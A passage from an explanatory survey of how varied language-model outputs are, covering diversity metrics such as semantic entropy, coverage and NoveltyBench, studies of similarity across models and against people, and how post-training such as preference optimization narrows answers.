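The set with two ideas is slightly more varied by mean similarity than the set with three. This ranking is reasonable if the concern is that different people will receive the same answer. If two people each get a different one of the ten answers, they will both have a river or both have a thief 49% of the time in the three-idea set and 44% of the time in the two-idea set. Someone reading all ten for ideas would prefer the three-idea set because it also contains the loom.

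Tan and colleagues calculate semantic entropy slightly differently. They sample ten possible next steps of a solution and group two steps together if each implies the other. To calculate the entropy, they add up the probabilities that the model gave the steps in each group, instead of counting the steps. Then they add the most probable step to the solution and repeat. This method may give short answers more weight than long ones, because each extra token lowers the probability of a text.

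### How much of the human range a model covers

None of these scores includes a baseline for how much variety to expect. Three distinct metaphors out of ten may be poor or normal, depending on how varied ten people's metaphors would be.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, therefore compare a model's answers with a sample of human ones. They represent every answer as a point, using embeddings, and count two points as a match if the distance between them is at most ε. They set ε by measuring how far each human answer is from its 15th-nearest human neighbor and taking the median. Two scores follow:

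coverage = human answers that match at least one model answer / all human answers

in-boundary rate = model answers that match at least one human answer / all model answers

Suppose that of 100 people, 20 compare time to a river, 15 to a thief and 5 to a loom, while the other 60 choose images that the model never uses. If ε is small enough to separate these ideas, the model's ten metaphors cover 40% of the human answers, and their in-boundary rate is 100%. The model's single loom metaphor covers all five human ones, so coverage depends on whether an idea appears at all, not on how often.

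Yang and colleagues tested five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on the Alternate Uses Task, the DAT and Harry Potter fan fiction. They measured what share of a set of human answers each model's answers covered, and compared it with the share covered by a second set of human answers, equal in number to the model's. At a temperature of 1, the models covered 50% to 55% on average, while the second human set covered 88% to 89%. At a temperature of 0.3, the models' coverage fell to between 21% and 40%.

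The models' low coverage came mostly from missing the less typical human answers, not from giving strange ones, since almost all their answers were within the human range. In fan fiction, the passages one model missed were more likely to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

Coverage is easier to interpret than an entropy value alone, but it needs a large human sample for every task. The in-boundary rate is also awkward as a measure of creativity, because any answer that nobody in the sample gave counts as outside the human range, whether it is nonsense or an excellent idea.

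### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that counts distinct answers. It has 1,100 requests that should produce different answers from different people. The researchers wrote 100, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every request ten times, at a temperature of 1 and without seeing its earlier answers.

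Two answers belong to the same group if a user who has seen one would probably gain nothing from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore belong together. Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model to make the same judgment. A program then uses this model to compare each answer, in order, with a random member of every existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

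The second score, utility, includes quality and discounts repeats. It assumes that a user reads one answer at a time and, after each, asks for another with probability p. Zhang and colleagues call p the user's patience and set it to 0.8. For k answers,

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer from 1 to 10, based on a model trained to predict human preferences. The factor nᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier idea. The fraction at the front rescales the total so that ten different answers, each with a quality of 10, get a utility of 10.

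Suppose that all ten metaphors have a quality of 8, and that the river first appears in position 1, the thief in position 3 and the loom in position 6. Those positions have weights of 0.224, 0.143 and 0.073, so the utility is 8 × 0.44 = 3.5. If the three had filled the first three positions, the utility would be 4.4, because more users would have read far enough to see them. It would be 1.8 if all ten metaphors were rivers and 8 if all ten were different.

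Of the 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, 12 gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten on average, and four more gave fewer than four. These are some of the results:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
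| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

One request was for the best car to get in 2023, and GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues print. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so a more mixed group would probably have differed even more. But any one of them would presumably name the same car if asked again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users may want a consistent recommendation, so a low score on this question isn't clearly a fault.

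The exact counts depend on the grouping program, which agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. If it wrongly judged one pair in five at random, both splitting matching answers and merging different ones, it would count ten wordings of one idea as about two distinct answers on average, and ten different ideas as only five or six. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the size of a gap such as that between 1.8 and 2.3.

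Scores for newer models are patchy. For three models from 2025, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* gives a NoveltyBench utility of 3.89 for Qwen3 235B, 3.24 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.26 for Gemma 3 27B. The first two are within the range of the older models, while Gemma's is slightly below the lowest older score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.36. The paper has no NoveltyBench scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 or any Claude 4 model, but the repeated "quasar" and "justice" suggest that the problem persists.

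In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) ran the test on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It gave 4.7 distinct answers on the 100 handwritten requests and 3.4 on those from ChatGPT users. These figures can't be compared directly with the original ones, because Misaki and Akiba took eight answers instead of ten and told the model to be diverse.

### Variety among acceptable answers

Variety is worth measuring only among answers that somebody could accept. A program that prints random letters would score extremely well on most measures of variety. Ten of its answers would share no words and fall into ten different groups, but they would all be useless.

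*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures what it calls effective semantic diversity. For code, the researchers run each program, which lets them measure quality and diversity together. For ordinary language, they use AI judges instead of people.

The simplest way to apply the idea is to discard unacceptable answers before counting the distinct ones. Suppose one model gives seven river metaphors, two thief metaphors and one loom metaphor, while another gives ten different metaphors, eight of which make no sense. Once those eight are discarded, the first model leads by three distinct answers to two, although the second had led by ten to three.

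Of the 20 models in the NoveltyBench results, Llama 3.2 1B gives the largest number of distinct answers, but so many of its answers are poor that its utility is lower than GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B gives fewer distinct answers than Llama but has the highest utility.

Including quality in the measure again raises the question of who decides what is good. If a judge mistakes unfamiliar answers for bad ones, a strict quality threshold will remove the answers that make a set varied. A test can determine whether a program works, but metaphors are scored by an AI judge, whose biases then affect the measure of variety.

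### Agreement with people

Tan and colleagues compared several of these measures with human opinion. They used solutions to 50 practical puzzles from the MacGyver dataset, generated by three models: GPT-4o, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode, and Qwen3 32B without it. For each pair of models, three people chose the one with the broader range of ideas, and the majority choice was used.

The researchers then calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance,

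κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The results were:

| Measure | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.49 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.37 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.35 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.34 |

If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.56 means that semantic entropy agreed with people on 78% of comparisons. The word-based measures would have agreed with people on 67% to 69%. Measures of meaning therefore came closer to human judgment than measures of wording, as the two sentences about rivers and flowing hours would suggest.

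Semantic entropy's lead over embedding similarity is less certain. Fifty problems and three pairs of models make 150 comparisons, so on the same assumption a difference of 0.07 amounts to about five comparisons. Tan and colleagues were also testing the measure they had chosen for their own benchmark, and they tested it on only one kind of task. Practical puzzles have fairly clear separate solutions, such as using a rope or using a ladder. Stories can differ in plot, tone and style at the same time, so it is harder for a program or a person to judge whether two stories express the same idea.

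## How alike the answers of different models are

When seven of a chatbot's ten metaphors are about rivers, trying another chatbot helps only if it tends to produce different ones. If other chatbots also mostly produce river metaphors, a million people using a dozen different products will still end up with much the same ideas.

How similar different models' answers are is therefore a separate question from how often one model repeats itself. Suppose one model always answers "river" and another always answers "thief". Each is completely repetitive, but they never agree, so a person who asks both gets two ideas. Now suppose two models both answer "river" 70% of the time, "thief" 20% and "loom" 10%. An answer from one matches an answer from the other 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), as often as two answers from the same model match. Asking the second model is therefore no more likely to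 produce a different answer than asking the first one again.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that real models resemble the second pair. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from a public set of chatbot conversations but tested similarity on only 100 of them. They ran more than 70 models 50 times on each of these requests, at a temperature of 1, and described 25 of the models in detail.

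The average embedding similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Repeated answers from a single model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, so switching models often lowered the similarity only modestly. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, had a similarity of 0.81. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though this is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

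Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar to each other. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answers, they would all come from one.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) calculates that under complete mixing, where it makes no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but we can't say whether it is high without knowing what number to expect from 25 truly varied writers.

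Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same objection to the similarity scores. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and a tone, so 0.8 looks misleadingly high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues gave for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

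The bottom of the cross-model range, 0.71, is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score. The top of the range is harder to explain this way. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. For repeated answers from one model, Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is still two to three times the baseline, but the difference is far smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

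The most memorable example in *Artificial Hivemind* was the metaphors for time, which seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and some offered several comparisons. For the original models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. So there was one cluster, about rivers, and a long list of rare alternatives.

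Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, travel and the Internet. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting metaphors from people online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

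### Seven models and 102 people

Two other projects do compare models' answers with people's. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The final version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), appeared in *PNAS Nexus*. The main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, because models from the same developer might be alike for reasons that don't apply to models in general.

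The tests were the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, a person starts from a word such as "candle" and writes up to 20 words, each brought to mind by the one before it. Wenger and Kenett joined each participant's answers to a prompt into a single text, computed its embedding, and measured the distance (1 minus the similarity) to every other participant's text.

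| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's. They scored slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. So a lack of originality doesn't explain the small distances between models. One model's list of uses for a fork may be inventive, but another model's list will probably contain many of the same uses.

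Part of the gap on the Alternate Uses Task may come from format. Models tend to write longer answers than people do, in a more uniform style, and this alone can make their answers look alike. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This cut the gap by about half, from 0.28 to 0.14, but the difference was still clear. The other two tests ask for single words, so format can't explain their results.

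They also compared five Llama models with each other, using more objects. The average distance was 0.441, almost as large as the 0.445 for the seven models from different developers. This suggests that a model's developer matters little here, although five models from one family are a small sample.

Online participants may use chatbots to answer surveys, which would make the human answers too similar. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspected bots and compared the remaining answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. The two sets were about equally varied. Any remaining chatbot use would have made the gap between people and models look smaller.

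Instructions to be creative made different models' answers somewhat less alike. With a prompt that asked for novel, bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance between models on the Alternate Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576. Even a prompt that asked for bland and generic answers raised it, to 0.492.

### Ten models write the same stories

Lists of words and uses are easy to compare but unlike most of what people ask chatbots to write. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared short stories instead. Their human stories came from a Reddit forum where users reply to each other's prompts with stories. They chose 44 prompts and took stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have copied the other.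 Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for every prompt.

Scoring how similar two plots are is hard, so judges made an easier choice. They read one story, then two others written for the same prompt, and decided which of the two had a plot closer to the first. If authorship made no difference, each would be chosen half the time. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed on 86% of them.

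| First story | Choice between | Judged closer | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a model | The same model and a person | Same model, 100% | 7 |
| By a model | A different model and a person | Different model, 91% | 28 |
| By a model | The same model and a different model | Same model, 89% | 18 |
| By a person | A model and another person | Model, 73% | 11 |

Switching models adds only a little variety. A model's story usually resembled another of its own stories more than it resembled a different model's (third row), but the different model's story was still much closer to the first model's than a person's story was (second row).

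These are small numbers, so Thennal D K and Hatzel used software to make 53,240 comparisons. A model summarized each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared the embeddings of these summaries to choose which of two stories was more like a first one. Its choices matched people's 82% of the time. The program chose a human story over a model's in only 9% to 17% of comparisons when the first story came from a model, and in 31% when it came from a person.

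The last figure means that human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that large models write a kind of average story. Suppose that human stories are points scattered around a center, and that their average squared distance from it is σ². The average squared distance between two independently chosen human stories is then 2σ², but between a human story and one at the center it is only σ². If a model always wrote the average story, its story would therefore be closer to most human stories than they are to each other, even though its output would never vary.

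The small OLMo models fit this pattern less well. Their stories resembled one another, but when Thennal D K and Hatzel used GPT-5 as the judge and kept only its most confident verdicts, OLMo and human stories were equally close to a human story.

These percentages depend on which models are included, since a human story has more competitors when many of the models are similar. The stories are also very short, and popular Reddit stories may not represent human fiction very well. But Thennal D K and Hatzel also passed the stories from model to model, asking each one to write something as different as possible from everything so far. The models' stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled the human ones.

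### Three years of new models

Most of these results come from a single generation of models, and the answers of newer models could be becoming less alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*.

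The releases fell in 27 months, which Patel and colleagues grouped into nine periods of three release months each. They measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period and fitted a straight line to the results. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the real requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

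To keep the providers that release the most models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues randomly picked one model per provider for each period and refitted the line, repeating this 1,000 times. The slope was negative every time, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on which models represent each provider, at least by this measure and on these prompts.

The size of the trend is less clear. The fall on the real requests is only about 6%, and there were few models in the earliest periods. Each model gave a single answer per prompt, so the data can't show whether individual models also became more repetitive. Patel and colleagues also embedded each list of uses as one text and didn't control for length or format, which considerably affected Wenger and Kenett's results. If newer models all write longer and tidier lists, the lists' embeddings could become more similar even if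 the ideas didn't.

Patel and colleagues take the trend as a sign that models are becoming less creative, but the distances alone don't show this, because bad answers can also increase them. If two models used to suggest different poor uses for a shoe and now suggest the same good one, their answers have become more alike but also better.

### Twenty-five ways to be alike

Later the same year, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They objected to the reliance on embeddings and used 25 measures, including embedding similarity, shared wording, vocabulary, grammar, length, use of lists, emotional tone, and how answers begin and end.

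To find out what embeddings miss, researchers asked eight people to rate pairs of answers to the same request. Three people rated each of the 90 pairs, first for overall similarity and later for similarity in meaning and form separately. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it only 2 out of 5 overall, with 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

Over all the pairs, the similarity between embeddings of whole answers had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. Using the same embedding model to match individual sentences between the two answers, in both directions, gave a higher correlation of 0.606. Sentence matching is more sensitive to whether two answers make the same points, while the embedding of a whole answer mostly reflects its topic. Even BLEU, which only counts shared runs of words, reached 0.538. With 90 pairs the exact differences are uncertain,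 and Qiu and colleagues had edited some of the answers to vary their form. Still, an embedding of the whole answer seems to be a rather imprecise way to compare ideas.

Qiu and colleagues then applied the measures to 18 recent models, with at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests. Because a difference in length and a difference in vocabulary have different units, they converted each result to a normalized score:

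N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

For answers to the same request, D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model, and D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models. D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all the models and requests. The score is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as different as random pairs. For embeddings, the score is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

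| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues describe different models' answers as "similar things in different words". The answers share much of their content, but each model tends to start and finish its answers in its own way.

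However, the normalized score uses random pairs of answers as its baseline, and these mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the same undemanding comparison. The embeddings in random pairs are so far apart that N would be high for almost any two models that stay on topic. In the raw figures, answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from one model, which doesn't look nearly identical. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank the measures, and they don't use it for changes over time.

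For those changes, they compared 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, taking one release per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). The distance between repeated answers from one model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures, and on 17 of those it fell, meaning the answers became more alike. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those it rose, meaning the models became less alike.

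| Difference between models in | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Type of opening | +85.1% |
| Type of closing | +169.0% |

The measures aren't equally important, though a count of 14 out of 21 weights them equally. Someone looking for a fresh metaphor gains nothing if one model ends with an offer of further help and another doesn't. The rise in sentence matching distance is the most relevant result, since that measure agreed best with people's judgments of meaning. But the rise could also be due to the models' answers now differing more in length, because the extra sentences in a longer answer may have no counterpart in a shorter one, even if both contain the same main idea.

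The sample is also narrow, with only five models, and so ten pairs to compare, in each year. The models differ in size and design from one year to the next. The significance tests resampled the requests but not the models, so we can't tell from them whether five other families would have shown the same trend. Qiu and colleagues left the large commercial models out of this part of the work.

### What the two trends have in common

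Patel and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both found that the embedding distance between models' answers fell, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Because they got this result with different embedding models and mostly different samples of language models, answers from different developers' models have probably become more alike in their overall subject and gist.

It is not known whether models have also become more likely to offer the same specific ideas. Patel and colleagues' embeddings are too coarse to show this, and Qiu and colleagues' finer measure suggests the opposite but covers only 15 models. A more direct test would sort many models' answers to the same request by idea, as NoveltyBench does for one model at a time, and check whether the number of distinct ideas per request falls from year to year. Human answers to the same requests, which neither paper collected,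 would also help.

The evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's is much stronger than the evidence for either trend. The difference appears in word lists, object uses and stories, and in ratings by human judges as well as comparisons of embeddings. A person who switches models can expect an answer with a different length and layout, and probably some new content, but much less new content than they would get by asking another person.

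### People who write with AI

The similarity of models matters most if it also makes their users' work more alike. In the best-known experiment on this, from 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write short stories with or without ideas from GPT-4. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, readers found the stories by writers with access to AI ideas better written and more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

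This outcome partly depends on how the AI produces the ideas. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends the experiment by using ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots. With these more varied plots, AI help could preserve the diversity of the finished stories.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. Overall, using AI made people's work more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. A shorter conference paper on the same 19 studies, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the size as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If variety scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from people working without AI would be higher than one from people working with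 it about 59% of the time.

The differences between models and people in Wenger and Kenett's tests were several times larger, at 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the standard deviations measure different kinds of spread. But it makes sense that people who use AI lose only some of their variety, since they can reject its suggestions and add their own ideas.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found that generative AI made people's ideas more alike, and that the effect was stronger when people needed ideas for a fairly specific purpose than in very open tests of divergent thinking. They also found a small effect in studies of real creative work outside the laboratory. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they compare this effect with fixation, the tendency of people who have seen an example to stay close to it.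 A popular chatbot can give similar examples to millions of people at once, far more than the single class that a textbook example reaches. There are also signs that the narrowing may continue after people stop using AI.

Wenger and Kenett point out that experiments of this kind have typically looked at a single model. People use different models in everyday life, which should reduce the effect somewhat, but probably not by much if the models' ideas overlap as heavily as they do in the tests.

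Most of these comparisons are with people who work without AI, but a person who wants help could also ask another person. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* reports a preregistered experiment in which 68 pairs of people and 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o worked on the Alternate Uses Task and on short stories, taking turns to go first. The pairs with AI produced ideas that were no more original or diverse than those of the human pairs, and their apparent advantage came mainly from GPT-4o writing more. People's own contributions were less creative when their partner was an AI. Human partners also worked together more effectively as the session went on. GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, so a newer one might be a better partner.

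## Why training narrows a model's answers and what widens them

A base model's answers usually vary more than those of the assistant built from it, so something in post-training reduces the variety. Researchers call the result mode collapse. One explanation comes from the mathematics of training on human preferences.

### How preference training sharpens a distribution

In preference training, people compare or rate answers, and developers use these judgments to give every possible answer y a reward r(y). They rarely maximize the reward alone, because the model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They also subtract a penalty for departing from the base model. If the base model gives an answer the probability p₀(y) and the trained model gives it p(y), training looks for the p that maximizes

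Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from the base model, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

At the best p, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, and solving for p gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

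where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities. If "river" was twice as likely as "thief" before training and raters like them equally, it is still twice as likely afterwards. But small differences in reward can have large effects when the penalty is weak. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7, and if it is higher by 3β, by about 20.

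Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't reward equally good answers equally, because people prefer familiar text. (This is a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench.) They cite findings from psychology that people come to like what they have seen often, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

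where u(y) is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. The base model's own probability stands in for typicality. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

Among answers of equal merit, training now raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the base model gives three equally good metaphors 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Two people who each ask for a metaphor would get the same one 38% of the time before training and 64% of the time after.

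To test for this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings. Within a pair, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

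The result supports the theory, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing is often both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the apparent bias may be good judgment. The test also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to calculate how much sharpening to expect.

### The lighthouse keeper

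The formula explains why a model keeps giving a common answer such as the river. It is harder to explain why models from different companies would give the same uncommon one. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story, using five simple wordings such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

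Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. Three of the words were names, Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%), and the rest were occupations such as "clockmaker" and "librarian". Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words. Only OLMo 3 has public training data, so they searched that, along with a collection of 2,700 recent novels. These are some of the rates per million words:

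| Word | AI stories | Novels | Web fiction used in pre-training | Fiction used in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training fiction than in novels or on the web, but still far rarer than in the models' own stories. About 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. Such stories make up 3.0% of the stories in the examples that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for its own answers. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when the training method is powerful.

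This suggests that preference data may be a cause but doesn't prove it. Preference training learns from the difference between accepted and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted ones. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the data wouldn't have trained the model to favor them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and towards the safest stories that remain, but they leave this for future work.

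The lighthouse is also hard to explain with the typicality theory. Sharpening makes a base model's favorites more dominant, but nothing in OLMo's web data suggests that a base model would favor Elias. It might still favor the name after the words "Write a story", which can't be determined from the word counts. Another possibility is that models learn habits from each other. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, points out that ChatGPT's output has spread across the web and into other companies' training data, so even models without preference training can pick up its narrow style.

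### Which stage of training does the narrowing

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of OLMo 3 saved after each stage of post-training to see when the variety disappears. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

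Two versions of the model went through all three stages with different data. Think learned to reason from examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct learned to answer directly, from examples with more sources. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance between final answers, leaving out the reasoning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

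| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, most of the loss of variety came before preference training began, so raters' taste for familiar text can't directly explain all of it. The two models that supplied Think's examples had already been through post-training, though, and may have passed on their own narrowness.

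Imitation doesn't always narrow a model, though. Instruct's first stage started from the already narrowed Think model, and training on more varied examples restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that some models' answers are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. The effect of preference training also depends on earlier training. It removed little variety from Think, which had little left, and much more from Instruct.

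The models lost variety mainly in meaning. On story prompts, Think's wording was much more varied than the base model's, but the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off Think's reasoning barely changed this. All the models had seven billion parameters and came from one family, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones.

### When narrowing is an improvement

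A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad, and nobody should mind if training removes those.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss was of this kind, using six tasks with checkable answers. They compared the drop in variety among all answers with the drop among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained when they counted only correct programs, so nearly all the lost variety was among incorrect ones. The figure was 38% on another programming test, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 83% for instructions about format. In mathematics and format, most of the narrowing affected correct answers too.

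Stories have no answer key, but an AI judge preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept practically all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. Someone who wants one story is better off with Think or Instruct. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists because each answer looks better, and only someone who compares many answers can see the loss.

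This is a good defense of post-training but a weaker defense of the narrowing. Base models are easy to beat because they are poor at doing what a prompt asks, and the stories may have been able to improve without losing variety. The defense is also weaker where people reasonably disagree. On a set of questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, and it is hard to believe that everything lost was a mistake.

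### Raising the temperature

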